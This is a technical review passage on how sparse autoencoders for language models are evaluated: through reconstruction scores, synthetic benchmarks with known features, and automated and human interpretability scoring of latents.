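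For the second, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text. In one pair of collections, one held the datasets built from Wikipedia and the other held the rest. Between 26% and 59% of the SAEs' directions matched between collections. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. At most 15% of its directions matched between two collections, and usually about 1% did. So similar data alone does not explain the matches between SAEs.

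The most surprising result came from testing the third prediction on three hierarchies with known answers: places, biological species, and the first letters of words. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents did best at every level. For words that start with "a", the parent latent's coverage fell and then recovered as the SAEs grew. With 512 latents, one latent was active on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups that shared their first two letters. With 2,048, the best "a" latent still covered all the "ah" words but only 24% of the "ab" words, because other latents combined "a" with a particular second letter. With 131,072, an "a" latent again covered at least 93% of each group, alongside separate latents for the pairs. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could have as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that too low an L0 had caused it.

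Peng and colleagues call the combined directions *molecules*. In their view, Einstein's parts are atoms that a larger SAE with a suitable L0 would separate. The same applies to the clusters of similar latents that Anthropic's researchers found around the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Since that SAE was already very large, they predict that its sparsity penalty was too strong. They also suggest that curved shapes can arise from atoms whose strengths are correlated, and show small groups of latents that reproduce the shapes for dates and colours.

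These results are good evidence against the view that SAE latents are arbitrary products of dictionary size, but weaker evidence for atoms. A latent can recur in every SAE because of the data and the training method, whether or not the model computes with it. The analysis of molecules also uses the latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for the atoms, which assumes the point in dispute. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption became more common as width went from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents. That may be the middle of the dip that Peng and colleagues predict, or a lasting difference between residual streams and embeddings. They name residual streams as a natural next test, and an informative version would increase the width and L0 together.

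## Reconstruction scores, and tests where the true features are known

Nobody can check an SAE's latents against a language model's true features, so most papers report how accurately the SAE rebuilds activations. This takes little compute to measure, and SAEs are trained to improve it. Accurate reconstruction would be good evidence of quality if an SAE could rebuild activations from a few latents only by finding the right features. In tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, some SAEs reconstructed the data fairly well while missing most of the features.

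### Explained variance and loss recovered

*Explained variance* compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

$$\text{explained variance}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|x-\mathbb E[x]\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

Suppose a model has four equally common activations, $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Their mean is zero, so their total variance is their average squared length, which is 5. An SAE that reconstructs the first number exactly and always returns zero for the second has an average squared error of 0.5, so it explains 90% of the variance. But if the later layers use only the second number, this SAE discards all the information they use. An SAE that kept only the second number would explain just 10% of the variance but leave the model's output unchanged.

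Researchers therefore also measure the effect on the model's predictions. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and record how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the geometric mean of $p$ is multiplied by $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$, a fall of about 26%.

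It is hard to say whether a rise of 0.3 is large, so many papers convert it into *loss recovered*. This uses a third run, in which the activations at that layer are all zero:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{\text{loss with zeros}-\text{loss with the SAE}}{\text{loss with zeros}-\text{original loss}}$$

If zeros raise the loss to 12, the SAE in this example recovers $(12-2.3)/(12-2)=97\%$. The percentage is high mainly because zeros damage the model badly. A much worse SAE that raised the loss to 3.0 would still recover 90%. If using the average activation instead of zeros gave a loss of 5, the first SAE would score 90% and the second 67%.

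Gao and colleagues had a similar result in 2024 with their GPT-4 SAE, which recovered 98.2% of the loss. They considered this figure misleading and instead estimated how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With the SAE's reconstructions replacing the activations at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

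The two kinds of score do agree in some comparisons. Among SAEs that differed only in size, Gao and colleagues found a smooth relationship between reconstruction error and the damage to the model's predictions. The relationship broke down when they changed the number of active latents after training. TopK SAEs also did less damage than other types at the same reconstruction error.

More recent SAEs still leave a good deal out. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, in its comparison of seven kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, gives the following figures for dictionaries of about 66,000 latents:

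| Active latents per token (L0) | Explained variance, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| 125–175 | 0.73–0.86 |
| 305–469 | 0.82–0.90 |
| 605–835 | 0.85–0.93 |

Explained variance depends heavily on L0, so a figure reported without L0 means little. It also depends on the training objective. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for a newer generation of Gemma models, with up to about a million latents. Its training included a Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption and a penalty on latents that are active too often. Both can make reconstruction somewhat worse, so a lower score than an older SAE's would not show that the latents are worse. Transcoder scores are not comparable with SAE scores, because the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* defines a transcoder's error only on the MLP's output, not on everything in the residual stream.

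### The unexplained remainder

Wider SAEs explain more variance, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs, and the fit was much better when they included a term that does not shrink as latents are added. This term is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and about 18% with 128, though both figures are extrapolated from the fitted curve. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary can represent with a few latents.

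In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vector $x-\hat x$. They ran public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations per model from ordinary text, and measured how much of the error a linear function of the activation could predict. In the example with four activations, a linear function could predict all of the error, because the error is always $(0,x_2)$. Linearly predictable error therefore suggests that the dictionary lacks certain directions. If the SAE had all the directions but chose the wrong latents on some inputs, the error would depend on those choices, and no single linear function could reproduce it.

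The linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. It predicted less for wider SAEs, as expected if wider dictionaries fill in missing directions. Engels and colleagues call the part it could not predict *nonlinear error*. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, this error stayed about the same size while the number of latents grew by several orders of magnitude. It shrank when L0 rose, so some of it may come from using too few active latents.

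Predicting only the squared length of the error was simpler and worked even better. A linear probe on the activation explained 70 to 95% of the variation in squared length, with lower values in the first and last few layers. Such a probe can work if the missing features are nearly perpendicular and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength, because each one present then adds a fixed amount to the squared length. Tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were usually ones that a large SAE reconstructed badly too.

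If the nonlinear error consisted of features that SAEs had not learned yet, a new SAE trained on it should find them. When Engels and colleagues tried this, the new SAE had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than one trained on the linear part. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict. The nonlinear error still affected the model's performance: when they inserted the two parts into the model separately, each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

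They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents made very little difference, so the one-pass encoder seems to cause only a small part of this error. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers helped more, which suggests that some error that looks irreducible at one layer has structure that is easier to find at another.

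According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that SAE errors might also be unusually damaging. In follow-up work, the gap disappeared when the random changes were in the direction from one real activation to another. The first comparison probably understated the damage that random changes can do, because a model can ignore noise in directions that its activations rarely take.

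### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

All of this concerns the part of an activation that the SAE misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the part it does explain comes from the right features, using synthetic activations built from known features. (They also compared ordinary SAEs with partly random SAEs on real models.) They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions. For each activation, they switched each feature on or off at random, so that about 20 were active at once, gave the active ones a strength of around 1, and added them up.

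They trained four kinds of SAE with the most favourable settings, which were 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. The closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.35.

In the first experiment, all features were equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding three out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents on every input, which limits the other solutions that training can find.

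In the second experiment, feature frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in language. The most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

SAEs miss rare features because leaving them out adds little to the reconstruction error. If an SAE leaves out a feature that is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, it makes an error of roughly the feature's squared strength on those inputs, so the error added on average is proportional to $p$. In this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, while the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE could miss all 1,600 features in the rarer half and lose less than one percentage point of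 explained variance.

Training may also use the latent for a meaningless pair of common features instead of the rare feature, because this can lower the error more. Two of the most common features occur together by chance on about 0.4% of inputs, roughly nine times as often as a feature of median frequency is active. Each time they do, a latent for the pair frees a place among the 20 active latents.

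The test is severe, however, because by the usual estimate for random directions, telling apart 20 active features out of 3,200 takes some constant times $20\ln(3200/20)\approx 101$ dimensions, and these activations had 100. TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so the directions could still be learned, and crowding alone does not explain why the other three failed. The percentages apply only to this set-up and are not estimates of how many features SAEs recover from language models.

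### Controlling how often latents are active

If training neglects rare features, one remedy is to reserve latents for them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* reports that in synthetic experiments, a latent reliably learned a feature when the two were active about equally often. The two frequencies had to match closely when there were many more features than dimensions.

The training method based on this finding, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), sorts the latents into groups and gives each group its own target for how often its latents should be active. In a typical run, the highest target is 50% of inputs and the lowest is 0.1% or less. If a latent is active more often than its target, the method lowers its bias, which makes it harder to activate. If a latent is hardly ever active, the method raises its bias. Ordinary training on the reconstruction error sets the other weights.

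One test used 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half the inputs contained three features and the other half 20, so no fixed number of active latents could suit them all. Every feature was active on about 9% of inputs. The SAEs had 8,192 latents. The table shows the share of features they recovered at two cosine similarity cut-offs.

| Training method | Recovered, cut-off 0.8 | Recovered, cut-off 0.9 |
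|---|---|---|
| TopK, 20 active latents | 100% | 98.4% |
| TopK, 30 active latents | 98.4% | 24.2% |
| TopK, 50 active latents | 94.5% | 23.4% |
| GBA, targets from 0.1% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GBA, targets from 0.1% to 1% | 38.3% | 3.9% |

GBA did not require knowledge of how common the features were, but it failed when all its targets were far too low. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore read these results as showing that recovery depends on such assumptions, not as a ranking of methods for language models. The test also provides little evidence about rare features, since all the features were equally common. A separate experiment compared GBA with a single-target version on data with one group of common features and one of rare features. GBA recovered clearly more features than the single-target version once the rare features were less than about 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones.

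The table also shows how much a recovery rate depends on its cut-off. A cosine of 0.8 allows an angle of up to 37 degrees between the latent and the feature, and a cosine of 0.9 allows up to 26 degrees. With 50 active latents, the TopK SAE recovered 94.5% of the features at the 0.8 cut-off but only 23.4% at 0.9, because most of the directions it found were more than 26 degrees off.

### SynthSAEBench

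Features in these experiments were independent of one another, which features of language are not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic test. Their standard data set, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. A program generates each activation as follows:

1. It draws one random number per feature. The numbers are correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
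2. It switches on every feature whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make frequencies fall with rank in the way word frequencies do (a Zipfian distribution), from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%.
3. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which each parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time. The child's strength rises and falls with the parent's.
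4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds the results together, and adds a constant vector.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

They use two main scores for recovery. The first, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), measures whether the directions are right. It pairs latents with features one to one, in the way that makes the total similarity as high as possible, and averages the absolute cosine over the pairs:

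$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}}|w_j\cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and $w_j$ and $d_i$ are the unit-length directions of latent $j$ and feature $i$.

The second score, *F1*, measures whether latents are active on the right inputs. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature with the closest direction. Suppose the feature is present on 100 inputs, and the latent is active on 60 of those and on 20 others. Its precision is $60/80=0.75$, its recall is $60/100=0.6$, and F1 is their harmonic mean, about 0.67. The two scores can differ, for instance when an absorbed parent latent has exactly the right direction but is inactive on many examples of its feature.

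No SAE had an average F1 above about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so a linear classifier could recover those features from the activations. SAEs with a higher L0 had better recall and worse precision, as in the first-letter tests on Gemma-2-2B.

Reconstruction scores were poor predictors of how well SAEs recovered the true features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but explained relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but scored poorly on both the features' directions and when they were active. They replace the ordinary encoder with a search that finds the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left.

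Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, so the activations should be harder to explain. Most SAEs did explain less variance, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, while their MCC and F1 fell. They were apparently using accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations more closely. This supports Bricken and colleagues' choice of a weak encoder. An encoder that closes the amortisation gap could therefore improve reconstruction while making the latents worse.

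Strengthening the correlations between features had a similar but milder effect. Explained variance rose and F1 fell slightly, as one would expect from hedging.

Matryoshka SAEs came first here but were among those that recovered under a tenth of the features in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues. One reason may be that SynthSAEBench is much less crowded. The estimate that gave 101 for a space of 100 dimensions gives about 210 for this space of 768. Korznikov and colleagues also used a different measure, the share of all features that the SAE had found, whereas MCC and F1 assess only the latents that the SAE has. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audits other metrics on the same data, includes an ideal SAE made of the 4,096 most common features. This SAE scores 1 on both MCC and F1 even though it lacks the other 12,288 features, so an SAE can have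 a high F1 while missing nearly all rare features.

### From synthetic data to language models

In these tests, every activation is a sum of a few feature directions, the case SAEs were designed for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. They also conclude that current failures come from the SAEs and their training, not from a wrong assumption that models store features as directions.

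The experiments show that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance and recover under a tenth of the features, so a similar figure for a language model cannot show that the SAE's latents are the model's features. The broader argument is less secure, because synthetic data can be harder than real activations as well as easier. Both data sets give features essentially random directions, regardless of which features occur together. In a language model, large overlaps between features that are often active together would cause interference and hurt predictions, so training may reduce those overlaps. If it does, the features may be easier to separate than random ones. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how common they are or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody knows how to set these values realistically in synthetic data, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge.

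Features might also combine in ways that a sum of independent lines can't describe. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie on curves. An attention head outputs a weighted average whose weights sum to 1, so more weight on one item means less on the others. Its possible outputs fill a shape with corners, and Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 that such shapes, rather than single directions, are the basic structure of a model's activations. Engels and colleagues cite small recurrent networks in which Csordás and colleagues found "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains. An SAE that recovered every feature in SynthSAEBench might still break up structures like these.

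The nonlinear error in real models could come from such structure or from imperfect SAEs. Synthetic data could help tell these explanations apart. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest generating activations under several theories of how features combine, training SAEs on each, and seeing which results most resemble those from language models. For example, if data made only of sparse sums produced a nonlinear error that stayed constant as SAEs grew wider, there would be less reason to look for another kind of structure.

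Networks trained on board games are a compromise between synthetic data and language models. In 2024 work cited by Engels and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues measured what proportion of a game's known features an SAE learned. The activations come from a real trained network, so researchers did not design their geometry. But the list of features comes from human knowledge of the game, and the network may represent the position using different features.

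## Testing what a feature means with human and automatic judges

Researchers can test semantic interpretability without knowing a language model's true features, because they only have to check whether a description of a latent predicts its activity or its effects. Large SAEs have too many latents for people to describe by hand, so language models now write and grade most of the descriptions.

### The automatic pipeline

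The method began with neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe what activates each neuron in GPT-2 and then test the descriptions. OpenAI, where they worked, released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and reported that people still wrote better ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper, open-source version for SAEs. It has three steps:

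1. **Collect.** The language model reads 10 million tokens of web text, and the software records where each latent is active.
2. **Describe.** For each latent, another language model (Llama 3.1 70B) reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. The active tokens are marked, with their strengths listed. It writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common.
3. **Score.** A scoring model receives the description and some unseen texts, and predicts where the latent is active. The score measures how well these predictions match the latent's real activity.

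Describing a million latents this way would cost about $200. Some latents never get a description because nothing in the collected text activates them. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens.

Researchers do the third step in several ways. In *simulation scoring*, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the scoring model predicts how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Suppose a latent, like the "don't stop" one that Gao and colleagues described, is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If each word counts as a token, its real activity on the text "Don't stop here, stop there" is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Someone given only the description "the word *stop*" would predict (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The correlation is 0.61 rather than 1 because the prediction is wrong on the second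 "stop".

In *detection scoring*, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, the scoring model only predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in the text. Given the same description, it would correctly predict that the latent is active, and the mistake about the second "stop" would not count. Detection is less strict about position but much cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each with Llama 70B costs about $590 by detection and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation. Researchers can use the savings to test each description on more texts, including texts where the latent is weakly active or inactive.

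A third method, *fuzzing*, marks some tokens in a text, and the scoring model judges whether the latent is active on those tokens. Paulo and colleagues compared scores from all three methods with people's ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted sample texts. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A detection score depends heavily on which inactive texts are in the test. Suppose the test for the "stop" latent has 100 texts on which the latent is active, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and 100 texts on which it is inactive. A hit is an active text that the description picks out, and a false alarm is an inactive text that it picks out. False alarms lower precision, and missed active texts lower recall.

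| Description | Inactive texts | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | random, 1 contains "stop" | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99.5% |
| "stop" after "don't" | random, 1 contains "stop" | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 80% |
| "stop" | 50 contain "stop" | 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 50 contain "stop" | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 80% |

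The overly broad description gets a nearly perfect score on random texts and easily beats the overly narrow one, but on harder texts the narrow one scores higher. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, used a latent like this one to explain the two kinds of error, and noted that simulation scoring also favours recall.

The 99.5% is even less impressive outside the test, where active texts are rare. Suppose the latent is active on one text in 10,000 and the word "stop" appears in one in 100. A million texts would then contain about 10,000 with "stop", and the latent would be active on only 100 of them. Someone using the broad description would predict that the latent is active on all 10,000, and would be right about 1% of the time. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to choose the inactive texts.

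### Misleading examples

The describing model can only summarise the excerpts it reads, and researchers often choose those on which the latent is most active. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that such examples can suggest a clear meaning that isn't there. BERT, a language model from 2018, produces a vector of 768 numbers for a sentence, and they called each number a neuron. In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia collection they began with dates, and in a collection of novels they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets.

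Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the source, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Patterns were about as common in the sets that most activated random directions, at 82%.

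Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and have something in common, even if the direction means nothing. They recommend testing every interpretation on several collections of text. Unlike these neurons, SAE latents are inactive on most text, so the effect may be larger or smaller for them.

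Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE latents based only on the most strongly activating excerpts were concise and good at ruling out inactive texts, but missed many texts on which the latent was weakly active. Sampling excerpts from the whole range of activity gave better scores on average, though some of the descriptions were too broad to be useful. Researchers who score descriptions only on the strongest examples will not notice the weakly active texts that narrow descriptions miss.

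### Texts that should activate a latent but don't

A latent that activates only on excerpts about harmful requests may still be inactive on many other harmful requests. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a latent is active on texts similar to the ones known to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured it without using descriptions of latents, so that a bad description could not be mistaken for a bad latent. They had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts similar to 15 excerpts that activated a latent, then counted how many of the new texts activated it.

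In a test of an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 latents had descriptions that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity estimate used only ten texts, so some of the low scores are due to chance. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, but would almost never score 0.2 or less. The 82 may therefore include some reasonably good latents.

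GPT-4.1-mini may have written texts that did not match, so Tian and colleagues checked this with human raters who did not know where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent.

Wider SAEs were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in smaller SAEs of all seven designs that Tian and colleagues tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption would produce this pattern, because a general latent stops firing on cases that specialised latents cover, but the test cannot identify the cause. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 were more sensitive, which fits the evidence that many SAEs use too few active latents.

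These averages cover only the latents that are easiest to test. Tian and colleagues left out latents that were rarely active or that stopped being active when the excerpts were shortened. This excluded 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs and 51% in SAEs with 65,000 latents, and the sensitivity of the excluded latents is still unknown.

### Wrong labels and shared labels

Some labels are wrong about what activates a latent. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent in layer 29 had the automatic label "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". They then steered the model against this latent and had it complete a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The model wrote about a coffin without steering, but with steering it avoided that word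 and used others such as "casket". The latent's effect was consistent with its activity, so the label was wrong.

Automatic tests can easily miss such an error. If the collected texts mention coffee much more often than coffins, the label predicts almost all of the latent's activity, and adding random texts on which the latent is inactive doesn't reveal the error. Ronge and colleagues found similar problems with two other latents. One, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on the exposure of a photograph. The other, labelled "Morocco", was also active on other words containing "mor". Another coffee latent, in layer 18, worked well. It was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it made the model write about coffee. Because these cases were hand-picked, we can't infer from them how often labels are wrong.

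A correct label can also fail to distinguish a latent from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. They labelled 101 latents "plural nouns", but their notes on these latents mention differences that the label leaves out, such as being active mainly in algebra or in several languages.

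McCann also expresses the problem in bits. Picking one latent out of 722 takes $\log_2 722\approx9.5$ bits. The label supplies 6.65 bits on average and leaves 2.85, the same uncertainty as choosing among $2^{2.85}\approx7$ equally likely latents.

Detection scoring cannot show whether a description distinguishes a latent from similar ones, because it tests the description against one latent at a time. If "plural nouns" predicts the activity of 101 latents well, all 101 get a high score. McCann proposes a *discrimination score* that compares each latent with the ones most similar to it in activity. The scoring model is given the latent's description and two texts, one that activates the latent but not its neighbour and one that activates the neighbour but not the latent. It has to assign the first text the higher probability of activating the latent. A description that fits both texts equally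 well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. This method takes roughly 32 times as many calls to the scoring model as detection does, and McCann has not yet tested it on real descriptions.

The 82.1% figure probably overstates the practical problem. It pools latents from two models and many layers, and a researcher who knows the layer can rule out most of the other latents with the same label. The labelled latents were also concentrated on a few points of grammar. But knowing the layer does not always help, because 46 of the 106 labels used more than once were repeated within a single layer and appeared in no other. McCann expects automatic labels to be shared between latents more often than human ones, but has not measured this.

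### What a latent does to the output

Descriptions based on activating texts may not explain what happens when a latent is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found little or no causal effect to support even GPT-4's most confident descriptions of neurons. Paulo and colleagues describe an SAE latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

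Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of describing latents by their effects:

- *VocabProj* multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores are the ones the latent promotes or suppresses most directly.
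- *TokenChange* sets the latent to a high value while the model reads some random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

In both cases, a language model then writes a description from the list of tokens.

They gave every description two tests. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the latent more on average. In the output test, they steered the model with the latent and with two random ones, and a judge had to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on the latent's effects did better on the output test, often by as much as 15 to 30%. Combining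 the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

A person also compared the two kinds of description for 100 latents. In 41% of cases they were similar. In 23% the effect was a more general version of what activated the latent, and in another 23% the two had to be combined to give the full meaning. For example, one latent was active on text about business competition, and strengthening it made the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest trade wars and bidding wars. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The comparison used only descriptions that had passed both tests, so bad descriptions alone don't explain the disagreements.

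The lists of tokens also helped to activate latents that had seemed dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 latents with no known activating text and found inputs that activated 62% of those from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLPs. Most of these inputs were a single token after the start-of-text marker. This is unlike ordinary writing, so the latents may still rarely activate in normal use.

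The output test is noisy, and an output description that lists tokens does little to explain a latent that tracks something hard to put into words, such as position in a text. A researcher who wants to steer with a latent needs a description of its outputs, but an auditor who wants to know which texts trigger it needs a description of its inputs.

### Judging latents without descriptions

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or that the describing model failed to put its meaning into words. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, remove this ambiguity by dropping the description. They count a latent as interpretable if someone who has seen texts that activate it can recognise a text that does not.

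In the main test, *intruder detection*, a judge sees five short texts. Four activate the latent, and one, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The active tokens are highlighted in the four texts, and a similar number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. The judge has to pick the intruder, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

On 105 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, people were right 64% of the time, and 78% of the time with the strongest examples. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Across latents, the rank correlation between the human scores and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.83. The scores of two people who judged a smaller set of 40 latents had a correlation of 0.87, so Claude agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. When Claude and the human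 judges differed, Claude usually scored the latent lower. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so it is not a good substitute for human judges. The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know SAEs well, so other people might do worse.

A variant of the test shows that a latent's meaning can change with how strongly it activates. All five texts activated the latent, but four came from one tenth of its activation range and the fifth from another. If a latent only marked whether a single concept was present, the judge could only guess which text was the odd one out. But with four of the strongest examples and one of the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not simple on/off detectors of one concept.

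They also tried replacing the judge with a small embedding model, which checks whether texts that activate a latent are more similar to one another than to other texts. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.42 before they trained it for the task and at 0.78 afterward.

In intruder detection, the "coffee" latent in layer 29 would get credit for responding consistently to "coff" without being given a misleading label. But a description is still necessary, because nobody can search for a latent or use it in an explanation without some idea of what it means. The test also does not measure sensitivity. A latent that was active on a random half of all texts about coffee could get a perfect score, because the intruder would almost never be about coffee.

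### Measuring separation between known concepts

Another way to avoid descriptions is to start from texts that people have already sorted into categories. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure how differently a latent behaves from one category to the next. For $k$ categories, let $p_i$ be the distribution of the latent's values on category $i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these distributions. The *concept-separability score* is

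$$S=\sqrt{\frac{H(\bar p)-\frac1k\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is 0 if the latent behaves the same way on every category and 1 if its values never overlap between categories. Suppose an on/off latent is active on all business news and half of sports news. Its average distribution is "on" 75% of the time, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The entropies for the two categories are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the score is $\sqrt{0.31}\approx0.56$.

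Fereidouni and colleagues averaged this over all the latents in two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and compared the result with the raw coordinates of the model's activations. On DBpedia, a set of texts in 14 categories, the coordinates scored 0.405, an SAE with about 16,000 latents scored 0.621, and one with about 65,000 scored 0.680. The order was the same on the other four datasets, though the gain was much smaller for emotions, where the coordinates scored 0.322 and the larger SAE scored 0.446. The separation is still far from complete, since on a dataset of parts of speech, about 18% of the most active latents in the smaller SAE were the same for all four categories, compared with 38% of the coordinates.

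Part of the gain may come from sparsity alone. By definition, a latent scores 1 whenever all of its activity falls in a single category, so a latent that is active on only one text gets the maximum score. Wider SAEs tend to have more of these rarely active latents. The result also depends on which categories people chose. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) identifies this need for labels as the main limitation of such scores and proposes a score that doesn't need them.

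### Descriptions from the decoder direction

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to describe a latent from its decoder direction alone. They add the direction to the model's activations while it reads a fixed request for an explanation, and train the later layers to produce the latent's existing description. After training, the model can describe new latents without any texts that activate them. (Natural language autoencoders, a related tool, describe whole activations instead of single latents.)

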